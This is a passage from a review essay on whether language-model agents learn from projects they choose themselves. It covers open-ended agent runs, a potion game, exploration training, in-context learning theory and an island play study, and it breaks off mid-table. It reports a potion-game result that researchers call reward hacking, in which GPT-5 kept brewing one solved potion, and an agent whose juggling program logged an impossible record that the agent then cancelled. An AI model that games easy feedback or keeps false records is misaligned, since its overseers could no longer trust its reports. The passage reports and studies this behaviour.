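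The 18 runs fell into three groups:

- Seven runs built projects. These were all six runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, and one of xAI's Grok 4. One GPT-5 agent, for example, made a system for managing personal knowledge.
- Four runs studied the agent's own behaviour by experiment. Two of these used Claude Sonnet 4, one Gemini 2.5 Pro and one Grok 4.
- Seven runs turned to philosophy, usually about the agent's own nature. They included all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1, one of which went from the Ship of Theseus to Gödel's theorems to theories of consciousness.

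The most technical project Szeider describes is an o3 agent's study of ant colonies. Ants that find food lay a pheromone trail, other ants follow the stronger trails, and unused trails evaporate. Programmers have long copied this behaviour to find good routes through networks, a method called ant colony optimization. The agent spent its first two cycles outlining the subject and analysing how the trails work.

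In the third to fifth cycles it proposed a "negative pheromone", a mark that steers simulated ants away from bad routes. It wrote the idea up as pseudocode that divides a route's attractiveness by 1 + τⁿ, where τ is the amount of negative pheromone and n sets how sharply it repels. An unmarked route keeps its full attractiveness, and a heavily marked one loses nearly all of it.

In the sixth and seventh cycles, the agent worked out the mathematics for a toy network with two routes, including the conditions under which the trails would settle or oscillate. It also connected negative pheromone with reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards to guide a learning program. It suggested that negative pheromone could keep a learner away from dangerous actions. It then planned an experiment on a grid and wrote a Python script for it.

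But the agent could not run code in this harness. In the tenth cycle it went through the script in a thought experiment, predicted that the shielded learner would fail much less often than an ordinary one, and found four bugs in its own program, including a missing evaporation step and a possible division by zero. The run ended with a plan to fix them.

The agent clearly chose this project and kept to it for ten cycles. It also found four bugs, and fixing them would improve the script. But progress towards its goal was measured by the number of failures on the grid, which the agent could only imagine, so if negative pheromone doesn't protect a learner, the agent could not have found that out in those ten cycles.

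A more modest project by a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent did include a real test. The project was to find out whether the agent could predict its own behaviour. The agent predicted that it would begin its ninth cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its saved description of itself. It concluded that it couldn't predict its individual actions and switched to predicting the type of action that would come next. The run ended before it could check. One failed prediction is very little evidence, but it came from what the agent did rather than from what it expected.

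Szeider counted memory operations, messages and characters written, and sorted the runs by type. He didn't measure whether the projects made the agents more competent. To find out whether the ant project taught the o3 agent anything, someone would have to compare it with a fresh copy of o3 on a new routing problem. The fresh copy may well already know most of the relevant mathematics from training.

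The three groups also may not be natural inclinations. The prompt described the agent as designed for "continuous exploration", and the operator's answers influenced some runs. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator encouraged it to investigate whatever interested it. Szeider set the models to produce output with little randomness, so it is less surprising that three runs of the same model often resembled one another. He thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data.

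### Calculators and prime numbers

Training data also seem to explain the choices of a much smaller model. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, built an agent on Qwen3-4B that could run its own code. At a fixed point in each run, the harness prompted the model to propose a task, which the island harness of Cloos and colleagues did not do. The agent then planned, wrote code, observed the result and tried again if necessary. The harness cleared the context between runs, but the agent could save notes to a file and read them in the next run.

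Over several runs without human supervision, it chose to write:

- a calculator
- a password generator
- a leap-year checker
- a prime-number checker
- a converter between Celsius and Fahrenheit
- a palindrome checker
- several programs that check for perfect numbers and square numbers.

Nachkov and colleagues report that the agent solved its own tasks very well, and they note that these tasks are common exercises in such models' training text. The model had probably never been trained to propose tasks, so it proposed the ones it had seen most often.

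The agent also repeated tasks because of the reset. If the notes don't mention the prime-number checker, the model is as likely to propose one as it was before. Sometimes the agent failed to record that it had completed a task. At other times it recorded the result but not the task, so the next run had no indication of what the result was for. The best remedy Nachkov and colleagues found was to encourage the agent to save the task, what it did, and the outcome together.

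Advice from people disappeared in the same way. When a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted its choice in the next run, but it didn't save the request, so the effect soon wore off.

Better notes made the tasks more varied, but an agent can't necessarily learn from varied tasks. If an agent could write a working leap-year checker on nearly every attempt, DECSTR's rule for choosing goals would give that task almost no weight, even if the agent had never written one before, because the success rate would be high and steady. The notes list the programs the agent has already written, but they don't show which programs it would find difficult.

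Nachkov and colleagues report informal observations without success rates, and their model is small, with four billion parameters. Other findings leave open whether language models in general prefer what they can already do. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) had five older models rate how motivated they were to do various tasks, and found that the models later tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher. The ratings also rose with the quality of the models' work, as judged by another language model, but the correlation was only about 0.33. The models tended to rate tasks as more challenging when they also rated them as more interesting, so they weren't simply favouring easy work. Testing whether an agent's choices teach it anything requires knowing both what it could have learned and what it did learn.

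### Six potions and a surprise test

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) used a game to measure which projects models choose and whether they could learn from them. The player is an alchemist who can brew six potions. Each potion has one correct recipe, a sequence of ingredients that the player must discover by trial and error. Four potions need two of four ingredients in the right order, which allows 12 possible recipes. The other two need all four ingredients, also in the right order, which allows 24. After each attempt the flask either fills or stays empty.

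The game begins with 12 practice rounds in which the experimenter assigns the potions. For the next 144 rounds, the player chooses which potion to attempt. The player then takes a surprise test, trying to brew each of the six potions four times without being told whether the attempts succeed. The human data came from 175 students who received no extra payment or course credit for learning recipes. Each language model played 50 games in text form, and its prompt included the full record of its earlier attempts.

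The surprise test is necessary because success during the free rounds depends on which potions the player chooses. A player who finds one two-ingredient recipe early and brews it for the rest of the game would score close to 100% in the free rounds. At the test, that player knows one potion in six and has to guess the others. A guess is right one time in 12 for the three remaining short recipes and one time in 24 for the two long ones, so the expected test score is (1 + 3/12 + 2/24) ÷ 6, or about 22%. A player who keeps moving on to unsolved potions fails more often in the free rounds but scores much higher on the test.

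The last column of the results below shows how often the player chose the same potion as in the previous round. For the rows marked "with reasoning", the prompt asked the model to think step by step before answering.

| Player | Success at chosen potions | Surprise test | Repeated the same potion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
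| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 79% | 100% | 30% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 99% | 32% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 85% | 38% | 69% |

GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people at the potions they chose but far worse on the test. GPT-5 scored 22% on the test, which is what the imaginary player with a single recipe would get. It never found the other recipes because it used nearly all its free rounds on a potion it could already brew. It couldn't have forgotten them, since every attempt was still in its context.

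Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning the exploitation of an easy source of positive feedback. That may be a little harsh, because the prompt described a game about making potions and included no instruction to learn all the recipes. A model that made the same potion a hundred times was doing what the prompt described. The result still shows that, without such an instruction, GPT-5 didn't choose its goals for what it could learn from them.

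It could have learned every recipe without lowering its score much. A player who never repeats a wrong recipe needs 6.5 attempts on average to find a short recipe and 12.5 to find a long one, or 51 attempts for all six potions, of which 45 are failures. If the player then succeeds in every remaining round, the free-round score is 99 out of 144, or 69%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came very close to this, with 70% in the free rounds and 99% on the test.

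Even Gemini learned recipes more than general principles. The test included two potions that had not been on the menu, whose recipes a player could work out from one of the four-ingredient potions. Gemini scored 9% on these two potions, while guessing would give about 8%. People scored 15%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur, a model further trained on data from psychology experiments, did poorly throughout. Claude nearly always chose the same potion again, usually the first on the list, whether or not it could brew it. Its poor performance seems to depend on the game's wording. When Molinaro and colleagues replaced potions with acrobatic moves but kept the same rules, Claude's success rate on the goals it chose rose from 7% to 45%. In that version, GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B showed the same gap between the free rounds and the test.

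Step-by-step reasoning helped the models with their chosen potions and narrowed the gap at the test without closing it. GPT-5 became nearly perfect at its chosen potions and repeated them even more often. It used the extra reasoning mainly to succeed at a goal and seldom to look for a better one.

The text format might have put the models at a disadvantage, so Molinaro and colleagues also had a newer model, GPT-5.4, play through a web page that matched the human version. It succeeded in 27% of its free rounds and scored 18% on the test. Unlike GPT-5, it often repeated a potion and recipe that had already failed. Trouble reading or operating the page could explain some of these results, but they don't suggest that a more human-like format would have led to more human-like choices.

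Molinaro and colleagues also checked whether memory affected the models' choice of goals by shortening the record they could see, in some games to the last 12 rounds. Most models then brewed less accurately in the free rounds, the test or both, but their pattern of choosing potions hardly changed. GPT-5 had made its poor choices with the complete record available.

Gemini chose well, but its success depended on having its record intact during the test. If the harness had cleared the record just before the test, Gemini would have had to guess every recipe, for an expected score of 7%. GPT-5's record was complete but contained little worth remembering.

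### How people chose their potions

The human data come from an earlier experiment by Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024), reported in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*. Many people stayed with unsolved potions, often trying the ingredients in a systematic order. Ordinary learning progress can't explain this, because it is zero until the first success at a potion, and a player who followed it alone would have no reason to continue.

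A combination lock suggests why. Someone who tries the combinations one by one keeps failing until the last moment, but each failure rules out a possibility. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues call this latent learning progress, and measure what remains to be done as

LLP = 1 − (recipes tried ÷ recipes possible)

with LLP set to 0 once the player finds the recipe. After nine different failures at a two-ingredient potion, LLP has fallen from 1 to 0.25, although the success rate is still zero. The player is getting closer and can know it.

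The researchers compared several statistical models of how people chose. The best one combined LLP with past success and accounted for about 63% of participants, compared with 12% for a model that used ordinary learning progress instead. People tended to choose potions they had mostly failed to make but that had few possible recipes left. After solving all six, some began rotating through them, as if rehearsing.

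The largest group, 75 people, succeeded in 59% of their free rounds and scored 86% at the test. But eight people settled on a few potions they had mastered, and their scores fell from 67% in the free rounds to 46% at the test. A few people therefore behaved like GPT-5, though less extremely. Both experiments offered a fixed menu of goals, so they measure how well a player chooses among given goals but not how well it invents its own.

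### Training a model to explore

If frozen models choose poorly because nobody trained them to choose, training might help. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried such training in three text-based worlds: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. For each world, they listed facts to discover, such as which rooms and objects exist and what an agent can do with them. Coverage is the share of these facts that an agent discovers within 100 steps when it is told to explore and given no task.

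Small open models covered little. Qwen3-4B covered 28.5% on average, and it often stopped early or went in circles. Further training on assigned tasks lowered its coverage to 18.8%. One model trained this way looked around a simulated bedroom once and answered that it was done. It then described the room mostly in generalities about household worlds and added that it needed to explore. Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5% without any special training by the researchers.

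Ye and colleagues then trained small models with coverage as the reward. The procedure collects eight attempts at exploring the same world, compares their coverage and adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. The researchers combined this with training on assigned tasks, using five task attempts for every exploration attempt. In the same bedroom, a model trained on this mix spent 49 steps opening drawers and picking things up, and covered 87% of the list. It found out, for example, that it could carry only one object at a time.

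The mixed training also improved Qwen3-4B's performance on assigned tasks. After training on tasks alone, the model solved 73.9% of them, and exploring first made no real difference (73.5%). After the mixed training, it solved 77.2%, or 79.5% if it explored first. In failed runs, it was also much less likely to repeat an action that had already failed.

These models learned to seek information, but the researchers decided what was worth finding. Measuring coverage requires a complete list of facts, which a programmer can extract from a small simulated world but not from an open-ended project such as the one about ants. Coverage also rewards breadth, so it gives an agent no reason to keep practising something difficult. Training on learning progress addresses that problem more directly, because it rewards the agent's own improvement.

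Animals can learn from exploring without reward, which psychologists call latent learning. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports evidence of the same effect in language models. How much an agent gains seems to depend on how well it explores. Ye and colleagues had various models explore each world and write a summary, then gave the summary to a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, which had to carry out tasks in that world.

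| Model that explored | Average coverage | Change in the second model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B, after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |

A good summary raised the success rate of a second model that had never explored the world itself. A poor summary was worse than none, probably because it filled the context with incomplete or misleading observations. The second model had the same weights in every row of the table, so the differences came entirely from the text in its context.

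## Does adapting within a context window count as learning?

Researchers usually use the term in-context learning when text in the context improves a frozen model's performance, as it did for the block-stacker within its first session. The term goes back to the 2020 paper on the language model GPT-3. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats in-context learning as learning without training, with the drawback of "long-term memory loss". *Nested Learning* (2025) defines it as a model's ability to adapt to a given context and learn from it.

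In-context adaptation, a more neutral name than "in-context learning", is a change in behaviour caused by text in the context window while the weights stay the same. Researchers disagree about whether it is a kind of learning or only looks like learning from outside.

### A fixed function with a changing input

Amayuelas and colleagues base the main argument against calling this learning on the fact that a frozen model's function from context to next token never changes. Given the same text at the start and end of its session, the block-stacker would produce the same probabilities both times. It acts differently later only because its input has grown.

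They therefore distinguish two kinds of change. In interaction-level exploration, the agent varies its actions, its context or the way it samples tokens, while the function that makes the predictions stays fixed. In model-level adaptation, the predictive structure itself changes, so that its predictions about the environment improve. They think curiosity needs both, and set out five requirements for it:

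- C1, predict the environment: the agent maintains predictions about how the environment will respond to its actions. Uncertainty about its own next words doesn't count.
- C2, update from interaction: the predictions improve during the episode because of what the agent observes, and not because of its earlier training or a fixed collection of documents.
- C3, act to learn: the agent chooses actions partly because it expects the results to improve its predictions.
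- C4, retain the improvement: the improvement is still available once the context that produced it has gone.
- C5, choose what to investigate: the agent decides for itself what to predict.

An agent that meets C1 through C4 is curious about questions someone else has set, and if it also meets C5, its curiosity is open-ended. C5 resembles the selection sense of "autotelic". C2 and C4 come closest to a test of learning from experience.

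Amayuelas and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that investigates a new material. A merely stochastic agent generates many hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its context. A curious agent predicts what each possible experiment would show under each hypothesis, and runs the most informative one. It then revises its hypotheses and uses them to choose the next experiment.

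None of this requires a change in the weights. The predictions can be stored in a memory, a table or a list of written hypotheses. In WorldLLM, a language model revises written hypotheses about how an environment behaves, and the agent looks for situations where those hypotheses give poor predictions. Amayuelas and colleagues count WorldLLM as an example of C1 to C4 even though the model's weights never change.

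This concession weakens the argument from the fixed function. If a revised list of hypotheses can be model-level adaptation, an unchanged network doesn't rule adaptation out. Nearest-neighbour classification, one of the oldest methods in machine learning, has the same structure. The program stores labelled examples and labels each new case according to the most similar ones. Its rule for comparing cases never changes and it improves only by storing more examples, yet people have long called this learning. A frozen model with fifty attempts in its context also has a fixed rule and a growing store, although the store is lost when the context is reset.

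### The replies they consider

Amayuelas and colleagues consider whether in-context adaptation already counts as the predictive improvement they require. A model's predictions become more accurate over an episode as relevant observations accumulate. One can describe this as Bayesian inference, in which training leaves the model with many possible interpretations of a text and each observation makes some of them more likely. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a frozen model could satisfy C1 and C2 this way, with some limitations, and call it a boundary case.

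They hold that it still fails C3, because nothing directs the agent towards actions that would improve its predictions, and C4, because the improvement is lost when the context ends. They add that better prompting or sampling can't fix either failure.

Amayuelas and colleagues are clearly right about C4 when a reset leaves the agent with only its opening prompt. C3 is less certain. In the potion game, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept giving up potions it could brew to work on ones it couldn't, which looks like acting to learn. Their proposed test for C3 requires that the agent prefer the more informative of two equally useful actions, and that this preference disappear when an experimenter removes the signal behind it. The second part can't be carried out yet because nobody knows where in Gemini to look for such a signal. For systems of this kind, they recommend concluding that curiosity "has not been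 demonstrated", which is weaker than concluding that it is absent.

In one study, researchers trained a policy to seek out the observations that would most improve a frozen in-context learner. The method worked only when the agent's actions didn't change the environment, which rules out tasks such as stacking blocks.

Another reply is that agents with tools already interact with the world: they run commands, read the results and change course. Amayuelas and colleagues answer that interaction is necessary but not sufficient, because an agent can come across useful information and ignore it. A third reply is that developers do update the weights when they fine-tune a model by reinforcement learning. But developers normally finish this training before people use the model, so it can't help an agent revise a prediction in response to what it has just seen.

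### What the context does inside the network

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks built from blocks with two main parts. An attention layer brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward layer then transforms the result using fixed weights. Several groups have shown that passing examples through these layers can have the same effect as training on them, which is the first argument for counting adaptation within a context window as learning.

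In the simplest case, the two are identical. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, studied prompts that contain pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden linear rule, followed by a new input. The ordinary way to learn such a rule is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a weight W to reduce the error. For N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a step size η, one step changes W by

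ΔW = −(η/N) × Σᵢ (W xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

Two made-up examples of the rule y = 3x are (1, 3) and (2, 6). If W starts at 0 and η = 0.4, the step changes W by 0.2 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 3, so the trained program predicts 3 × 5 = 15 for a new input of 5.

An attention layer can reach 15 without computing W. It multiplies each known output by the match between its input and the new input, here their product, and adds up the results: 0.2 × (3 × 1 × 5 + 6 × 2 × 5) = 15. This is the same arithmetic with the 5 moved inside the brackets. But if the two examples are then deleted, the attention layer predicts 0, while the trained program still predicts 15.

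Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a single attention layer, simplified by removing a standard operation called softmax, can reproduce one step of gradient descent. When they trained such layers on randomly generated regression problems, the layers' predictions almost exactly matched those of gradient descent. Training had therefore produced a network that carries out a learning procedure while its weights stay fixed. However, the researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited part of what happens in real models.

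Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, dropped that simplification. They showed that whatever a context does to a block's output, one could get the same output by removing the context and changing the weights of the feed-forward layer. Let W be the first weight matrix of that layer. Suppose the attention layer passes on a vector a when there is no context and a + δ when there is. The smallest change to W that has the same effect as the context is

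ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ ÷ ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives Wδ, so (W + ΔW)a equals W(a + δ), which is what the block computes when it reads the context. Dherin and colleagues checked a fuller version of this result on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million. They also fine-tuned the feed-forward weights on the same examples they had put in the context. The error fell in a similar way under both methods, and the weight changes pointed in similar directions.

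Dherin and colleagues say that a model does not update its weights as it reads. The hardware never computes ΔW, and the equivalence is between the real computation and an imaginary one. The formula also holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. Such a network can't learn a rule from examples, yet the formula gives it an "implicit update" for every context, so the existence of an implicit update is not evidence of learning. Writing the updates as gradient descent isn't evidence either, since any sequence of weight changes can be written that way. The evidence for learning comes from the comparison with fine-tuning, which covers only linear regression.

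The implicit update also differs from training because it depends on the token the model is processing. Suppose W is 4 and the context raises a from 2 to 3 for one token. W must then change by 2, because (4 + 2) × 2 = 4 × 3. If the context raises a from 1 to 3 for another token, W must change by 8. In general, no single change to the weights can exactly replace the context for every token, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights that is used for all later inputs.

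Dherin and colleagues fitted one fixed weight change, a "thought patch", to as many as 100 different inputs for a given context. The patch came close to reproducing the context's effect on new inputs. They tested this on a one-layer network doing linear regression. Saving such a patch into a model would make the context's effect survive a reset, but the model would no longer be frozen.

Later work has mostly extended the mathematics. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) derives the corresponding changes for blocks like those in Google's Gemma models. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) leaves analysis of the implicit updates in models trained on language to future work.

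### Learning a task or recognising it

Even if a context works like training, the examples in it might only show the model which of its existing abilities to use. Someone who speaks French and German may need only two words to tell which language a stranger is speaking, but those words didn't teach them the language. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) analysed models whose training text mixes many hidden tasks. They proved that, under mild assumptions, such a model can pick up one of these tasks efficiently from examples in its prompt. They concluded that the model here is identifying the task more than learning it.

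The experimental evidence is mixed. In a review, Dherin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which replacing the examples' labels with random ones hardly hurt performance, as one would expect if the models used the examples only to recognise the task. They also cite later work in which larger models picked up labels that the experimenters had switched, which a model can't do just by recalling the usual labels.

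In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, De Wynter (2025) tried to limit how much the models could rely on recall. De Wynter started from a standard definition in learning theory, "probably approximately correct" learning. A learner sees labelled examples and must then, with high probability, keep its error on new cases below some limit. The definition doesn't restrict how the learner does this, so a frozen model with examples in its prompt qualifies if it performs well enough.

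The experiment covered nine tasks built from artificial strings, grids and lists, such as judging whether a string contains an even number of zeros or whether a series of moves leads out of a maze. Four models, including GPT-4o, each made 1.89 million predictions, with up to 100 examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and on average peaked at 50 to 100. In one variation, de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words. Accuracy was very low with few examples, but with enough of them it came close to the accuracy with proper instructions. The models must have inferred the task from the examples, which is evidence that they were learning it.

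But the results varied widely between tasks. With the best type of prompt, the models averaged 94% at finding a pattern in a string, but only 63% at judging routes through a maze, where guessing would give about 50%. They averaged 16% at working out the balance left in a vending machine. Accuracy also fell when the test cases and the examples came from different distributions, especially with prompts for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning, but not a robust one.

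That standard is demanding. Conventional programs in the same experiment, such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods, also got worse on unfamiliar distributions in every task they were tested on except counting zeros. Nobody takes this to show that decision trees don't learn. The language models tested are also old now, and none was a reasoning model. De Wynter expects reasoning models to do better but to have similar weaknesses.

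*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu et al., 2025) takes a middle position, that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but doesn't amount to running an independent symbolic algorithm. How much recognition explains probably depends on the project. A model that writes a leap-year checker may need only to recognise a familiar exercise. But the block-stacker found out from its own attempts that the top block was landing off-centre. This fact about its particular arm could not have been in the training text, so it must have come from the session.

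### Learning compared with what?

Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what has to change. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent as a function λ from histories to probabilities over actions, where a history is the full sequence of actions and observations so far. By this definition every agent is a fixed function, even DECSTR, whose weight updates are part of how early experience affects later actions. So the fact that an agent's function from experience to behaviour stays the same doesn't show that the agent isn't learning.

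To say when an agent learns, Abel and colleagues compare it with a chosen set of simpler agents, which they call a basis and write Λ_B. A learning rule σ picks one member of the basis for each history. The basis generates the agent if some learning rule satisfies

λ(h) = σ(h)(h)

for every history h that can occur. In other words, one can describe the agent as switching between members of the basis in response to its experience. They treat this switching as an implicit search and take it to be the behavioural signature of learning.

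Whether the frozen block-stacker learns depends on the basis. Suppose the basis contains every rule that responds only to the latest observation. Early in the session, when the latest observation shows two stacked blocks and a third in the gripper, the model releases the third block at once. After several failures, it responds to the same observation by checking the coordinates first. No single rule in the basis could produce both responses, so the model is switching between rules, and by this comparison it learns.

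Now suppose the basis contains every possible setting of the model's weights, with each setting treated as a complete agent that reads its whole context. The frozen model is one of these agents, and it is the same one before and after the failures, so by this comparison it doesn't learn.

Abel and colleagues prove that for any agent in any environment, infinitely many bases generate the agent without containing it. Excluding the agent matters because any set that contains it generates it trivially, since the agent can be selected every time. The rules that respond only to the latest observation meet this condition, since the block-stacker isn't one of them. The possible settings of its weights don't meet it, because one of those settings is the block-stacker itself.

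By the theorem, a frozen model counts as learning by some non-trivial comparison, but so does every other agent. For example, a machine that alternates between moving left and moving right, whatever it sees, learns nothing. Yet if the basis consists of "always left" and "always right", the machine switches between them at every step forever. It therefore meets even the definition of a continual learning agent, which is one that never settles on a member of the basis.

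A frozen model with hourly resets could qualify in the same way. It moves away from its opening behaviour during each session and returns to it at each reset, so it never settles on one rule for responding to the latest observation. It would keep searching indefinitely without accumulating anything from one session to the next.

Abel and colleagues recognise that whether an agent counts as learning depends on the choice of basis. They conjecture that any definition of learning needs some such reference, and argue that in practice the choice isn't arbitrary, because designers work with particular parts that can change. Their example is a neural network whose weights gradient descent can adjust. Anyone who uses that basis will conclude that a frozen model isn't learning. But a harness designer can't change the weights and works with prompts and files, so it makes more sense for them to ask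 whether the agent's behaviour changes with what it has read.

### One bit across a reset

The machine that alternates between left and right goes wrong in an obvious way: nothing it observes affects what it does. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, provide a measure of exactly this effect. An agent's plasticity is the amount of information that flows from its observations to its later actions, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. For observations O from time a to time b and actions A from time c to time d, in a given environment, plasticity is

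I(O → A) = Σᵢ I(O from a to b ; Aᵢ | observations before a, actions before i)

where i runs over the times of the actions, and only observations made before an action count towards its term. Each term is the amount by which knowing the observations reduces uncertainty about the action, after allowing for what earlier observations and actions already reveal. The alternating machine has a plasticity of zero, because its actions are predictable without knowing anything it saw.

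A small example shows how a reset affects this quantity. In session one, a lamp lights up red or green with equal probability. In session two, the lamp is off and the agent has to press the button that matches the colour it showed. Suppose the agent does nothing in session one that would reveal the colour to an observer. Only one term of the formula then matters, which is the uncertainty about which button the agent will press minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the lamp's colour.

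| What the agent has in session two | Information from lamp to button | Correct presses |
|---|---|---|
| The context of session one | 1 bit | 100% |
| Nothing, after a reset | 0 bits | 50% |
| An accurate note | 1 bit | 100% |
| An accurate note that it misreads 10% of the time | About 0.53 bits | 90% |
| A note that always gives the wrong colour | 1 bit | 0% |

With the context intact, the lamp's colour determines which button the agent presses, so the choice carries the full bit of information about the colour. After a reset, the agent can only guess, and the colour doesn't help predict its guess. The accurate note restores the bit without changing the weights.

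If the agent misreads the note one time in ten, an observer who knows the colour is still uncertain about the button. That uncertainty is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits. A 10% error rate removes this much information because nobody can tell in advance which presses will be wrong.

The last row shows that the lamp can influence the agent's choice without improving it. Suppose a fault makes the agent write "red" when it sees green and "green" when it sees red. It then presses the wrong button every time, but its choice depends on the lamp as completely as it would with an accurate note, so the measure is again one bit. The agent would do better with no note. Plasticity is necessary for using the lamp, but plasticity doesn't show that the agent uses the lamp well.

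The calculation treats the note as part of the agent's memory. If writing the note counted as an action, the note would already reveal the colour, and pressing the button would add no new information. The formula would then assign the whole bit to session one, even though the agent behaved identically. Abel and colleagues allow for versions of the measure that follow the agent's internal state instead of its actions, but these still require a decision about whether a file belongs to the agent or to its environment.

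The lamp also has to be unpredictable. In a fully deterministic environment, plasticity as defined here is always zero, because an agent's actions determine everything it will see. A program that gets faster each time it runs through the same fixed maze therefore has zero plasticity, even though it is improving. So plasticity and improvement can each occur without the other.

In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) built an agent that pursues influence for its own sake by maximising a step-by-step version of plasticity. The agent could choose between a room where it could move freely and predictably and a room where every action moved it to a random place. It headed for the random room, where it had a constant supply of unpredictable observations to react to but nothing to learn about controlling its movements.

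Researchers on artificial curiosity have long faced a similar difficulty, called the noisy TV problem, in which an agent that seeks out surprises can get stuck watching static. Amayuelas and colleagues recount that the remedy was to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Static never becomes more predictable, so the agent earns no reward for watching it.

A test of learning therefore needs to measure success as well as influence. For C2, Amayuelas and colleagues propose comparing an agent that has made a controlled set of observations with one that hasn't, and checking whether the first makes smaller errors on new cases. For C4, they propose two resets, one that clears the context but keeps the agent's stored state and one that erases both.

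In the lamp example, an agent with an accurate note would press the right button after the first reset and guess after the second. This pattern would show that the improvement came from the stored note. An agent that did well after both resets must have got the answer some other way, perhaps because the lamp was always green.

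## Can an agent learn from its own projects by keeping notes?

The note about the lamp worked because someone had already decided that the colour was worth recording. An agent that sets its own projects doesn't know which observations it will need later. Cloos and colleagues tested whether such an agent's notes help anyway. They let agents choose what to do on the simulated island for thirty hours, then gave them goals that had been kept secret. They then cut single passages from the notes to see which abilities the agents lost.

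### Thirty hours without a task

Each agent, which the researchers call Eko, consists of Claude Opus 4.7 running in the coding assistant Claude Code, a simulated body and a folder of files. The island has raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Its highest platform, the Spire, is too high to reach by jumping from the one below. The agent can walk, stop and jump, and it can pick up, place or throw objects. It receives a list of objects with their coordinates instead of images. A rock that lands hard enough produces new cubes, a mechanism the researchers hid for the agents to discover.

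Each agent keeps two memory files. One is a log of events, which it may add to but not change, and the other holds techniques and beliefs, which it may rewrite. After each hourly reset, the harness puts the whole second file into the new context, along with a one-line summary of each event in the log. Five minutes before a reset, it prompts the agent to update its files. The resets also kept the agents active. In earlier trials with one long session, the agents slowed down after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

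The agents received encouragement but no task. One file described Eko as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of learning new things. Whenever the agent ended its turn, the harness sent the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."

In five further runs, the researchers removed the description of Eko and cut the rest of the prompt to little more than the location of the folder and the manual. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This weakens the suspicion that the agents were curious only because the prompt instructed it, but doesn't remove it. These agents still had the memory files, which open with instructions to record techniques, verified facts and untested hypotheses, and the place for hypotheses hints at what to do.

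The choice of model mattered more than the description. Five agents built on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6 had the full prompt but did far fewer kinds of things. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower.

### Signs of play

Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents' behaviour has four features that scholars of play have long described:

- The agents made up unnecessary rules. Agent 1 put eight cubes around a monument and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground.
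- They returned to finished activities and varied them. Agent 12 drew a different figure with the cubes in each of 25 consecutive sessions.
- They used make-believe. Agent 10 laid out a clock face and, at four o'clock, stood in it as the hour hand.
- They set goals but held them lightly, and seemed to act for the sake of the activity.

The researchers gave transcripts to another language model, which rated episodes on each feature by comparing them with examples of human play. Agents built on Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as agents built on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

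The last feature matches the own-sake sense of "autotelic", and agent 10 provides the best evidence for it. In its 22nd hour, this agent ran a program that juggled two blocks and reported fifty successful cycles in 2.4 seconds. The agent noticed that this was impossible, since a thrown block takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. The program had been grabbing each block again almost as soon as it let go. The agent cancelled its record, added a pause, completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds and corrected its notes.

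The agent cancelled its juggling record, although nobody had asked for one and keeping a false one would have had no consequences for the agent. This shows that it took its own rules seriously, which is typical of play. Its motive remains uncertain, because a coding assistant that has learned to check its results would probably have cancelled the record too, whatever made it start juggling.

### Four goals the agents had not seen

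After thirty hours, each of the 13 agents had one hour in a fresh copy of the island to pursue an assigned goal. Thirteen new agents with the same model and prompts but empty memory files did the same. There were four assigned goals.

| Goal | Agents with thirty hours of notes | Agents with empty notes |
|---|---|---|
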